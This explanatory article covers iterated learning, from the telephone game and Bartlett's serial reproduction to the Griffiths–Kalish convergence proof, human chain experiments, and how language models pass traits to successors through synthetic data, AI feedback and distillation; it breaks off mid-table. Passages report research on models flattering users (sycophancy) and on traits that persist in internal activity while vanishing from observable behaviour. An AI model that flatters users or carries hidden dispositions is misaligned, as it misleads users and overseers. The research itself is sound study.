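# Iterated learning and the drift of values across generations of language models

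## Iterated learning and how models come to train their successors

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from data produced by an earlier learner, who learned in the same way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now learn partly like this, because older models write much of the text used to train new ones. An older model may flatter its users, refuse certain requests or favour one side of a moral dispute, and some of these leanings can pass to the model that learns from it, and from there to the next. After many rounds, the models' values might stay close to what the first developers intended, fade, grow more extreme, or settle into something that no developer chose.

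### From the telephone game to simulated languages

The children's game of telephone is a simple example of iterated learning. The first child whispers "the vicar keeps newts" to the second, who whispers what she heard to the third, and the last child hears "the vicar keeps nuts." Each player is one generation in the chain. "Newts" turns into "nuts" more often than the reverse because people talk about nuts more than about newts and hear what they expect. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), a review of research on features that languages share, makes the general point that changes in iterated learning are not random but reflect the learners' biases.

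In studies published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one participant read a story or look at a drawing and reproduce it from memory. The next participant received that reproduction, and so on down the chain. Bartlett called this method serial reproduction. One of his stories was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale from a culture that his participants did not know. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* recounts how they rearranged the events, added causal links that they felt were missing and dropped whatever did not fit their idea of a story. Drawings drifted towards conventional forms. The chain lets distortions build up, because each participant starts from a version that someone with similar expectations has already changed. It does not cause the distortions, since a single person who recalled the story several times distorted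 it in much the same way.

Around 2000 the linguist Simon Kirby used computer simulations to ask whether this process could explain why languages have structure. In the model presented in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001), a teacher passed its language to a student, who then taught the next student. There was no natural selection among the simulated speakers and no reward for communicating well. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of such a language. Each meaning combines two attributes, such as a colour and a shape, and each attribute has five possible values, making 25 meanings. The first language pairs meanings with words at random.

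Now suppose that a student hears the words for only some of the 25 meanings. The student can pass on an arbitrary word only after hearing it, but can work out an unheard word for "red square" from other words that contain the parts for "red" and "square". Ten such parts cover all 25 meanings. When a regularity appears by accident, students extend it to meanings whose words they have not heard, which gives the next student clearer evidence of it. Over the generations, the random language becomes systematic. Looking back on this work in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) reported that simulations with very different kinds of learner reached similar results, and that, up to a limit, structure evolved faster when each learner saw less data.

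Kirby also raised the objection that the programmers may have built the structure into the learners. Nobody could say exactly which structures a given learning program was biased toward. That difficulty led Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish to treat the problem mathematically, and in 2007 they proved that, under certain assumptions, a chain of learners converges on the biases its learners started with.

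### Priors, bottlenecks and selection

A player in the telephone game expects some sentences more than others. Her prior is how probable she thinks each sentence is before she hears the whisper. Her posterior is how probable she thinks each one is afterward, and it combines the prior with what she heard. The prior hardly affects the posterior if the whisper is clear, but mostly determines it if the whisper is a mumble.

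Young zebra finches learn their song from an older bird. When researchers started a chain with an abnormal, degraded song, the song quickly returned to the normal wild form as it passed from tutor to pupil (reviewed in Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014, *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*). The chain began without a normal tutor, so the normal song came from what young finches are disposed to learn, in other words from their prior.

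The word "prior" has a looser meaning for a language model, since no one can list the probabilities the model assigns to every hypothesis. A model's prior is what it tends towards when the data leave the matter open. For example, a set of arithmetic exercises gives little guidance on whether to flatter the user, so a model trained on it will mostly keep flattering as much as before.

The bottleneck is the limited amount of data that passes from one generation to the next, such as one whisper or the handful of words that a simulated student hears. The bottleneck can be far wider in language models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, passed 50,000 passages of text between generations and expected this larger amount of data to slow the influence of the prior without removing it. Rare material is the most likely to be lost between generations, which contributes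 to model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on model output.

Selection is any step that decides which outputs the next generation learns from. If every player in the telephone game thought up several versions and whispered only the funniest, the chain would drift towards jokes, whatever the players had expected to hear. Kirby's 2001 simulation had no such step, but the training of language models has many. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues had another model grade the passages and kept only the best 70 per cent.

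### How developers train a model

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes. In pretraining, the network starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour outputs that a person or a program has marked as better over those marked as worse. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another model's outputs, or the probabilities that the other model gives to each possible next token.

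These terms overlap. Distillation describes where the training data comes from, and the others describe how or when the model learns from it, so pretraining a model on another model's writing is also distillation in a loose sense.

### How one model's output reaches the next

The most deliberate way for models to train their successors is through synthetic data, text that a developer has a model write for training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents this in unusual detail. Four of the six models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which the team estimates that about 10 trillion, a little under half, are synthetic. Two older models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote much of the synthetic text. Some of it passed through both, so a single corpus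 can already involve a chain of three models. Qwen3 solved mathematics problems, GPT-OSS rewrote the solutions as dialogues, and the K2 models trained on the dialogues, which alone came to 1.5 trillion tokens.

Synthetic training text carries the habits of the model that wrote it. When GPT-OSS wrote programming exercises for the corpus, 73 per cent of them ended by wishing the reader good luck, often with a rocket emoji. The team noticed and removed the phrase. A slight bias in how the dialogues treat risk or authority would be much harder to spot, and the team's checks were not designed to find one. The team filtered mainly for defects such as cut-off or endlessly repeating documents. It left most of the synthetic text unverified even for correctness, because a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound working.

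Researchers at the AI company Pleias and several universities went further in *It's All Training* (2026), training models entirely on synthetic text with no separate fine-tuning stage. They generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Two smaller models learned to write questions and answers by training on a leading model's examples, then produced material for the corpus in bulk. The researchers deliberately built some dispositions into this material. They designed a fifth of the factual questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

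AI feedback is a different route because it passes on a model's judgements. One model ranks several candidate answers, and preference optimisation then trains a newer model to favour the winners. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) observes that older models may write the candidates or do the ranking. The new model can take on the ranking model's preferences without seeing any text that model wrote.

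Distillation in the strict sense, where a successor trains on its teacher's probabilities, can carry more information per example than ordinary text. The probabilities show how likely the teacher was to produce each possible next word, while the text shows only the word it produced. Outsiders can also collect a model's answers in bulk and fine-tune their own model on them without the original developer's consent, which Roe and colleagues list as a form of model theft.

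Models can help train their successors through the web without anyone planning it. Developers collect web pages for pretraining, and a growing share of those pages contain text that a model wrote or revised. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the AI-text detector's errors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained such text in August 2026. Since January 2025 the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

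This figure is not the share of AI text in a new model's training data, because it counts pages rather than words and includes human writing that a model merely edited. The share also varies by site. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least linked. Developers also filter the text they collect. The K2 Team used automatic classifiers to sort its web text into quality tiers, and such filtering could lower or raise the share of AI text, depending on which text the classifiers score highly. The web estimate does show that a developer who orders no synthetic data will still train on the output of earlier models.

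### Reset and continued chains

Suppose a developer trains a base model (the model from which a round of further training starts) on some text, then has the resulting model write new text for the next round. The developer still has to decide which model to train on the new text.

In a reset chain, the developer trains a fresh copy of the original base model in each generation, so only the previous model's text carries over. In a continued chain, the developer trains the previous model further, so the next generation inherits its weights as well as its text.

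What happens to a leaning depends heavily on whether each round trains a fresh copy of the model or continues from the previous round's weights. In a reset chain, the leaning must be passed on through the data at every step, and whatever the fresh copy fails to pick up is lost. In a continued chain, it is already in the weights when the next round begins, and each round can add to it. The telephone game corresponds to a reset chain, with new players who all bring much the same expectations. A continued chain is more like one person who repeats a story for years, each time from memory of the last telling.

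The reset chain is also closer to the mathematical theory, which assumes that every learner starts with the same prior. Guo and colleagues chose it for that reason, and because it separates the effect of the data from the gradual drift of the weights. In a continued chain the prior changes, because each generation starts from what the last one learned. Roe and colleagues ran preference optimisation in both kinds of chain and got different results, so a finding about reset chains may not hold for continued ones.

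Commercial practice has elements of each. A company that keeps updating a released model on fresh user feedback is running a continued chain. When it pretrains a new model, it starts from untrained weights, so the new model inherits nothing directly, though the training text may contain a good deal of the company's older models' output. Chains can also form unintentionally, as Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where they call a chain of models a lineage.

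### Values as measurable tendencies

A model's values, in the sense that experiments can test, are tendencies in its choices and judgements that are stable across many questions. Researchers can measure what a model does, and whether the next generation does it more or less, without settling whether the model cares about anything.

Researchers usually speak of traits, a broader term than values that covers any measurable tendency in behaviour. Roe and colleagues studied seven, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck. They asked each generation a set of questions and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score every answer from 1 to 100 for the trait. This makes it practical to repeat the measurement over many generations, but the results depend on the scoring model's judgement. Vo and colleagues studied a simpler trait,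 a fondness for owls, by counting how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. Few people would call this a value, but it is easy to count, and the untrained base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

It is easier to tell from a model's behaviour that it has a tendency than that it has lost one. Vo and colleagues retested their tenth-generation models without the default system prompt, the standing instruction that normally precedes a conversation. The models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving models that started the chains.

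## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, from *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (2007), is about learners who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose every learner in the chain is a sampling learner, who picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Far enough down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the prior probability of that hypothesis, regardless of what the first learner heard or how much data each learner passes on. Griffiths and Kalish were writing about human languages, but the proof works for any set of hypotheses, and they expected legends, religious concepts and social norms to follow the same pattern. If the theorem held for language models, the values of a distant generation would depend on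 what each new model is disposed to learn, and the first model's values would have no effect on them.

### Bayes' rule and the step from one learner to the next

In a simple example, two dialects, A and B, differ in one word. Speakers of A say "sofa" 80 per cent of the time and "couch" otherwise, and speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears one word from the previous speaker, settles on a dialect, and says one word to the next learner. Before hearing anything, every learner gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

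Bayes' rule gives a learner's posterior:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis (a dialect) and d is the data (a word). P(h) is the prior. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the word if the speaker uses dialect h. P(d), the overall probability of the word, is the sum of each hypothesis's prior times its likelihood. For a learner who hears "sofa", the prior times the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for B. These sum to 0.56, so the posterior for A is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. For a learner who hears "couch", the posterior for A is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27.

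Griffiths and Kalish assume only that learners behave roughly as if they did this arithmetic in their heads. They interpret the prior broadly, as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. Innate constraints, limited memory and experience with other subjects can all contribute to the prior.

The next step is to work out how likely a dialect is to survive from one speaker to the next. A speaker of B says "couch" 80 per cent of the time, which leads the learner to A with probability 0.27, and "sofa" 20 per cent of the time, which leads the learner to A with probability 0.86. Overall, the learner ends up with A with probability 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.86, or about 0.39. The same sum for a speaker of A gives 0.74. In general:

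P(learner picks i | speaker holds j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j), added up over all possible data d

These transition probabilities are the same in every generation and depend only on the current speaker's hypothesis. The process is therefore a Markov chain, and mathematicians have well-developed methods for working out how probable each hypothesis is in the long run.

### The proof

A stationary distribution over hypotheses is one that stays the same from one generation to the next. We can show that the prior is stationary by assuming that the current speaker holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability, P(j), and following the chain for one generation.

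1. The speaker produces data d with probability Σ P(d | j) × P(j), added up over all hypotheses j. This is P(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule.
2. The learner therefore picks hypothesis i with probability Σ P(i | d) × P(d), added up over all possible data d.
3. By Bayes' rule, P(i | d) × P(d) equals P(d | i) × P(i). The sum becomes P(i) × Σ P(d | i), and the probabilities of all the possible data under a single hypothesis add up to 1.

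That leaves P(i), so the learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. In the dialect example, if the speaker uses A with probability 0.6, the learner uses it with probability 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.6.

A standard theorem on Markov chains guarantees that a chain with a different starting point also converges to the prior, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle through them at fixed intervals. Griffiths and Kalish also give an informal reason, which is that the starting data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior influences the outcome again in every generation.

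Statisticians were already using this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw random examples from probability distributions that involve several quantities and are too complicated to draw from directly. They hold all the quantities but one fixed, draw that one at random given the others, then move on to the next and repeat. After enough rounds, the draws follow the distribution they wanted. A chain of sampling learners does the same with two quantities, alternately drawing a hypothesis given the data and new data given the hypothesis. Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to iterated learning, and psychologists have used chains of human learners to measure the prior that people share.

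### How fast the chain moves, and why it never stops

If the first speaker uses dialect B, the chance that a learner uses dialect A is 0.39 after one generation, 0.53 after two and 0.57 after three, and it tends to 0.6. If the first speaker uses A, the chance is 0.74, 0.65 and 0.62 over the same three generations, and it also tends to 0.6.

In both cases, each generation shrinks the remaining gap to about 35 per cent of its previous size. This factor is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. With only two hypotheses, it equals 1 minus the two switching probabilities, or 1 − 0.39 − 0.26 = 0.35. The effect of the starting dialect disappears almost at once when the factor is near 0 and lasts for many generations when it is near 1.

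More data slows the drift, because a learner who hears more words is more likely to identify the speaker's dialect correctly, but it doesn't change where the drift ends. If each learner hears three words instead of one, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.66, and with ten words it rises to 0.95. A chain that starts from B comes within one percentage point of its final value after 4 generations with one word per learner, 10 with three words and 78 with ten.

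Language models train on far more than ten words, so a chain of them could stay close to its starting point for a long time even if every assumption of the theorem held. It would drift faster on questions that the training text rarely covers.

The final figure of 0.6 is a proportion across many chains. If a thousand chains ran side by side, about 600 would be using A in any late generation, but each chain would keep switching between languages. In the one-word example, a learner with an A-speaking teacher still switches to B 26 per cent of the time. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, points out that a single chain also uses each language, in the long run, for a share of generations that matches its prior probability. With ten words per learner, a chain keeps dialect A for about 49 generations on average before it switches, and B for about 32, so someone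 who watched one such chain for 20 generations could easily conclude that it had settled permanently.

### Learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis

A maximising learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which gives it the best chance of learning the teacher's language. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its weights step by step, can count as a form of maximising. A chain of maximising learners does not end at its prior.

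In the dialect example, suppose each learner hears one word and has a prior of 0.6 for A. A learner who hears "sofa" gives A a posterior of 0.86 and adopts it, while one who hears "couch" gives A a posterior of 0.27 and adopts B. Each learner therefore adopts the dialect that matches the word. Each dialect has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by the other in each generation, so the probability of A settles at 0.5 and the learners' preference for A has no effect on it.

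If the prior for A rises to 0.85, hearing "couch" lowers the probability of A only to 0.59, which is still more than half. Every learner from the first onwards therefore adopts A, whichever word it hears. The threshold is a prior of 0.8, where the preference for A exactly balances one word of evidence against it.

With two words per learner, even a very weak prior preference for A can have a large effect. One "sofa" and one "couch" cancel out, so a maximising learner who hears both always chooses A. A learner with an A-speaking teacher switches to B only after hearing "couch" twice, which happens 4 per cent of the time. A learner with a B-speaking teacher switches to A after hearing "sofa" at least once, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Since a switch to A is nine times as likely as a switch to B, the probability that a learner speaks A settles at 0.9. Any prior on A between 0.5 and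 about 0.94 gives the same result.

| Prior for A | Words per learner | Sampling learners end at | Maximising learners end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

Griffiths and Kalish found the same contrast in a simulation with 260 possible languages. When languages with a systematic structure had a combined prior of 0.5, sampling learners used them about half the time, while maximising learners who saw only one or two examples always used them. When the combined prior was 0.01, sampling learners still used them occasionally, but maximising learners never did.

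A learner can also average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one. Griffiths and Kalish showed that such a learner produces data with the same probabilities as a learner that samples a hypothesis, so the data in the chain converges to the same distribution.

Maximising learners also have a statistical counterpart, stochastic EM, which is a variant of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Statisticians use EM when some of their data is missing, for example when they can see a scatter of points but do not know which cluster each point belongs to. They use their current guess about the clusters to estimate the missing data, revise the guess to fit that estimate as well as possible, and repeat. In stochastic EM, they fill in the missing data with a single random draw. A chain of maximising learners follows this procedure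 with no observed data, where the speaker's words are the random draw and the learner's choice is the revised guess.

From this link, Griffiths and Kalish infer that a chain of maximising learners should centre on the hypothesis with the highest prior, and stray from it more when learners switch more readily. This is only a rough guide, since in the one-word example with a prior of 0.6, the chain spends as much time on the less probable dialect as on the more probable one.

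### How a weak bias can produce a near-universal trait

Linguists have long debated why certain features occur in almost every human language. One explanation is that people are born with strong constraints on what they can learn. The theorem for sampling learners seems to support this, since a feature that appears in 95 per cent of languages would need a prior probability of 95 per cent. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths argued in a 2006 conference paper, *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, that strong constraints do not follow if people choose the most probable language instead of sampling. They published the argument under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2007.

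Their example concerned regularity, the tendency to express different meanings in the same way, as when most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed". A language in their model assigned each of four meanings to one of four classes. It was fully regular if all four meanings belonged to the same class and fully irregular if each had its own. The learners had only a weak preference for regularity. Their prior made each fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one, and gave the four fully regular languages a combined probability of only 2.3 per cent.

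With maximising learners and a 5 per cent error rate, fully regular languages made up 58 per cent of the final distribution when each learner saw ten examples, 70 per cent with six, and 84 per cent with three. A narrower bottleneck therefore increased the effect of the bias, which explains why the bottleneck mattered in Kirby's earlier simulations. Dowman and colleagues found that the outcome depended on which languages the learners preferred over others, but often not on how strong the preference was.

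It is hard to infer learners' bias from the outcome of a chain, because a trait that nearly every late generation shares may come from a strong bias or from a weak one that the chain has exaggerated. Kirby describes a simulation in which the learners' biases could evolve by natural selection. One population began with learners who could acquire only one type of language, and the other with learners who had no preference. Both ended with a very weak bias towards that type, yet almost everyone spoke it. Because the chain exaggerates weak biases, natural selection does little to maintain strong ones.

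### What the theorem assumes

The match between the prior and the final distribution depends on several conditions besides sampling. Each of them can fail in practice.

The theorem requires all the learners to share one fixed prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated learners who judged how often a grammatical rule applied. Some weakly expected it to apply in about 67 per cent of sentences, and others firmly expected about 9 per cent. Chains with only one kind of learner ended where the theorem predicts. In chains with equal numbers of both, the average expectation was 38 per cent, but the rule ended up applying in only 27 per cent of sentences. The learners with firm expectations needed a lot of evidence to change their minds, so the others adapted more.

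A small minority can have a large effect in this way. When 95 per cent of the learners had no preference and 5 per cent strongly favoured the rule, the population followed the rule almost 80 per cent of the time. With maximising learners, the population almost always followed it by the hundredth generation. A continued chain of language models breaks the assumption differently, because its prior changes with every round of training.

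Learners must also have a correct model of how their data arises. Navarro and colleagues give the example of jurors who vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. All have heard the same evidence, and each gives the plaintiff's case a probability of 0.6. If jurors treat the previous vote as new information that is 90 per cent reliable, they count the same evidence twice. The probability of a vote for the plaintiff is 60 per cent for the first juror and rises towards 67 per cent for later jurors.

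Learning from several teachers can cause a similar problem. In Smith's model, each learner had to settle on one language even when the examples came from speakers of different languages. A disproportionate share of learners settled on the more common language, so its lead kept growing. With a prior of 0.6, a 5 per cent error rate and three examples per learner, the favoured language rose from half the population to 98 per cent. If it started below about 45 per cent, the other language took over, so the outcome depended on the starting point. Smith suggests that the original result might hold again if learners knew their data came from several sources. The training text of a new language model also comes from many people and models.

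The theorem assumes that no data comes from outside the chain. Suppose that each learner in the dialect example also hears one word from a lifelong speaker of B, and treats both words as evidence about the same dialect. For sampling learners, the probability of A then settles at 0.40 instead of 0.6. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011), Perfors and Navarro derived an approximate rule for such cases. The chain ends near the posterior that learners would reach, on average, from the outside evidence alone, which is 0.39 here. In their experiment with people, the languages that emerged depended on the objects participants had to name as well as on what participants preferred. For a chain of language models, newly written human text could have the same effect as the lifelong speaker.

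Selection also breaks the result. Suppose someone discards half of the "sofas" before the next learner hears them and makes the speaker try again until a word gets through. Learners who don't know this end at 0.5 for A instead of 0.6. Learners who knew about the filter and allowed for it would end at 0.6, because their model of the data would be correct. Selection can also act on the speakers, for instance if speakers of one dialect attract more pupils. Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to large populations only on the assumption that no language gives its speakers such an advantage, and they warned that selection could easily disrupt the result.

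Finally, the chain must be able to move between hypotheses. If speakers of A always said "sofa" and speakers of B always said "couch", a single word would identify the dialect with certainty. The chain would keep its first dialect forever, even if the prior strongly favoured the other one. A little noise or overlap between the dialects removes this problem, though the chain may then move very slowly.

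### Preserving the starting hypothesis

The theorem also assumes that every learner receives the same amount of data. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) imagine a speaker of Quenya, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, who teaches it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another English speaker, and so on. If every lesson is the same length, the learners eventually teach each other plain English. Chazelle and Wang proved that Quenya can survive indefinitely if each lesson is slightly longer than the last.

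When the lessons stay the same length, every generation carries the same small risk of losing the starting language, and over enough generations a loss becomes practically certain. The risk in any one generation falls exponentially as the learner receives more data. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the logarithm of the generation number, the risks shrink so quickly that their total stays below a chosen limit, even over infinitely many generations. For a finite set of hypotheses, the following number of examples for the learner in generation t is enough:

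m = (4 / D²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

Here n is the number of hypotheses, p is the prior of the starting hypothesis, and ε is the acceptable risk of losing it. D measures how much the data from the starting hypothesis differs from the data of its closest rival. A starting hypothesis with a low prior or a close rival therefore needs more data.

In the dialect example, D² is 0.36. Dialect B has at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving in every generation if the first learner hears 52 words, the hundredth hears 103 and the ten-thousandth hears 154. The learners still prefer A, but each hears enough evidence to overcome that preference.

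The guarantee is more demanding when the hypotheses lie on a continuous scale, as they might if the question were how strongly a model holds some value. In the first continuous case Chazelle and Wang analysed, the amount of data must grow roughly in proportion to the generation number. If learners can pick their teachers at random, roughly logarithmic growth is enough again.

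## Human chains: learning rules and invented languages

Psychologists have tested the theorem on people by having each participant learn from the previous participant's answers. These chains usually converge, but to show that they converge on the prior, researchers need evidence, independent of the chain, of what people were disposed to believe beforehand. Bartlett's stories and drawings are little help here, because nobody had established in advance what his participants would expect of them.

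### Learning a rule from the last person's guesses

*Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) used a task for which that information already existed. In function learning, people see pairs of quantities, usually as lengths on a screen, and try to work out the rule that connects them. Earlier studies had found that people's first guesses tend to follow a rising straight line, where more of one quantity means more of the other. People also need the least training to learn this kind of rule.

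The participants were 288 psychology students. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and moved a slider to set the height of a vertical bar. During training, the computer then displayed the correct height, and students who had missed it had to correct the slider. After 50 training trials, each student answered 50 more without feedback, half with bars from the training set and half with new ones. Those 50 answers, mistakes included, became the "correct" answers for the next student. The students didn't know that their answers would be passed on.

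The first student in each chain learned one of four rules: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve, or a random pairing of widths and heights. Each rule had eight chains of nine generations. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students' answers settled on a rising line within a few generations. Chains that started with a rising line kept it throughout.

The other four families were producing a falling line at the end of the experiment. Three had started with a falling line and one with random pairs. Kalish and colleagues suggest that people give falling lines some prior probability too, though much less than rising ones. That would fit the theorem, which concerns proportions across many chains. If falling lines had a prior probability of one in eight, about four of 32 families would produce one in any late generation.

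The starting rule probably mattered as well. Three of the eight families that began with a falling line also ended on one, compared with one of the other 24. If the starting rule had stopped mattering by the ninth generation, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. Some families had probably not had time to move away from their starting rule. The one family among the other 24 that ended on a falling line began with random pairs, so its members must have arrived at that rule themselves.

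This experiment comes closer than most to testing the theorem, because the evidence of people's bias came from other participants and other methods. But it tests only the direction of the bias. Earlier studies had shown that people favour rising lines, but not how probable people consider them, so there was no figure to compare with 28 in 32. A chain of maximising learners could also end on rising lines nearly every time, even with a much weaker preference. Kalish and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the final distribution in detail would require far more data.

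### How two names for an object become one

Languages tend to lose unpredictable variation. Old English, for instance, went through a period when the object sometimes came before the verb and sometimes after it, until one order displaced the other. Yet adults who learn two names for the same object often use each about as frequently as they heard it. This suggests that they don't dislike such variation, though that would be an obvious explanation for its loss.

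Reali and Griffiths (2009) first confirmed this with single learners in *The evolution of frequency distributions*. Thirty students saw six objects ten times each, with one of two invented names each time. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object. When the less common name had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in training, they chose it on average 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5.0 times. Only six of the 30 students stuck to a single name for every object.

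Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task as a chain, with fifty new students in ten families of five. Each student's choices determined how often the next student saw each name. By the fourth generation, every object in every family had only one name.

Their model shows how a bias that is almost invisible in one person can have this effect. It describes the learner's prior with one number, here called b. When b is below 1, the learner expects one name to dominate. When b is above 1, the learner expects a fairly even mix, and when b is exactly 1, the learner considers every mix equally likely. After hearing a name x times out of ten, the learner's average estimate of how often speakers use it is:

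(x + b) / (10 + 2b)

A b value of 0.026 fitted the chains best. With this value, a learner who heard a name three times in ten would estimate its frequency at 30.1 per cent instead of 30, a difference far too small to notice in an experiment on single learners.

The prior matters much more once a name has disappeared. Each student's ten choices vary partly by chance, so eventually a student picks the same name all ten times. The next student then sees no examples of the other name, although the test still offers it. With b at 0.026 in the model, that student has a 98 per cent chance of also choosing that name all ten times. If b were 1, the chance would be 52 per cent, and the missing name would often come back.

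Reali and Griffiths call this a weak bias with a strong effect. It is weak because a few examples outweigh it, but the expectation itself is extreme. Before hearing any names, a learner with this prior would see about a 93 per cent chance of hearing the same name ten times out of ten. The chains therefore ended roughly where the theorem for sampling learners predicts, without the exaggeration that Dowman and colleagues found with maximising learners. Reali and Griffiths also fitted a maximising model to the same data. It assigned the next student's actual answer a typical probability of 0.30, compared with 0.41 for the sampling model, so these students behaved more like sampling learners.

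The agreement between the prior and the outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reali and Griffiths estimated the prior from the same chains. If the chains had ended somewhere else, the estimated prior would have been different too. The experiment shows that a model of sampling learners can describe the chains well, but it isn't independent evidence that the chains converged to what the students expected.

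A control experiment with coins gives some independent support. Most people expect a coin to be fair, so the researchers could say in advance which way the chains should move. The first participant in each of ten families watched ten flips, which the experimenter fixed at nine to one by secretly switching to a coin with two heads or two tails. Each participant then predicted ten more flips, and those predictions set the proportions of heads and tails that the next person saw. In nine families, the predictions moved towards an even split. The disappearance of names in the word experiment was therefore not just a side effect of the chain procedure.

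In the tenth family, the first participant saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails. The next participant saw only tails, and the family's predictions stayed at the extreme. These participants may have concluded that the coin was loaded. A two-part prior fitted the data significantly better, with 95 per cent of its weight on a coin very close to fair and 5 per cent on one that strongly favours one side. Like the families with falling lines, this one shows that a few chains can settle for a while on a less popular hypothesis.

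### When participants have different priors

The theorem requires everyone in a chain to share one prior, which people are unlikely to do. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which a few learners with firm priors swayed the others, and also ran an experiment with people. They concluded that a mixed chain can end with a result that matches neither the average participant's prior nor any individual's.

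The six students who used one name for every object raise the same possibility for Reali and Griffiths's chains. Perhaps most students had no bias, and a minority of strong regularisers removed the variation for everyone after them. If a fifth of the students in the chains were like those six, a family would have had a 59 per cent chance of including at least one in its first four generations, and the chance that all ten families did would be only about half of one per cent. Since all ten families lost their variation, these students probably don't account for the whole effect, though they may have sped it up.

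This makes it harder to use chains to measure what people believe. A researcher who sees every chain end with the same result might conclude that all participants lean that way, when some lean strongly and others hardly at all. Testing participants one by one could reveal such differences, but the naming experiment shows that a single learner's bias can be too small to detect.

### Invented languages that lose their words

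Learners have more to remember in a language than in a line or a pair of names, and more ways to simplify it. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked participants to learn an "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first language had a different random word for every picture.

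The experiment ran four chains of ten people. Each participant studied 14 of the 27 pictures with their words, then typed a word for all 27. These answers became the language for the next person, who studied a new random selection of about half. Many participants did not realise that the test included pictures they had not studied, and believed they were reproducing the language as well as they could.

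The languages became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured errors by counting the letters they had to add, remove or replace to turn one participant's word into the previous participant's. On a scale from 0 (identical words) to 1 (completely different words), the average error fell by 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Towards the end of some chains, participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, including the words for pictures they had not studied.

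This was possible because most of the words had disappeared. After ten generations, the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4 different words left for the 27 pictures. In one chain, "tuge" meant anything that moved horizontally and "poi" meant anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Colour no longer affected the choice of word in any of the four chains, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens."

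Kirby and his colleagues had expected the languages to become compositional, with each part of a word expressing one part of the meaning, as in the earlier simulations. Kirby later described the ambiguous languages as perhaps obvious in retrospect. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* reports an explanation from Hannah Cornish, who argued that all those simulations had in some way prevented learners from using the same word for many meanings. This shared restriction may partly explain why such different learning programs had all produced compositional languages.

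### Why ease of learning favours a single word

A degenerate language uses the same word for every meaning, and a holistic language uses a separate, unrelated word for each. The example below uses made-up words to compare both with a compositional language.

| Meaning | Degenerate | Holistic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | poi | kimo | neki |
| Black square | poi | sul | nepa |
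| Red circle | poi | wage | luki |
| Red square | poi | tenu | lupa |

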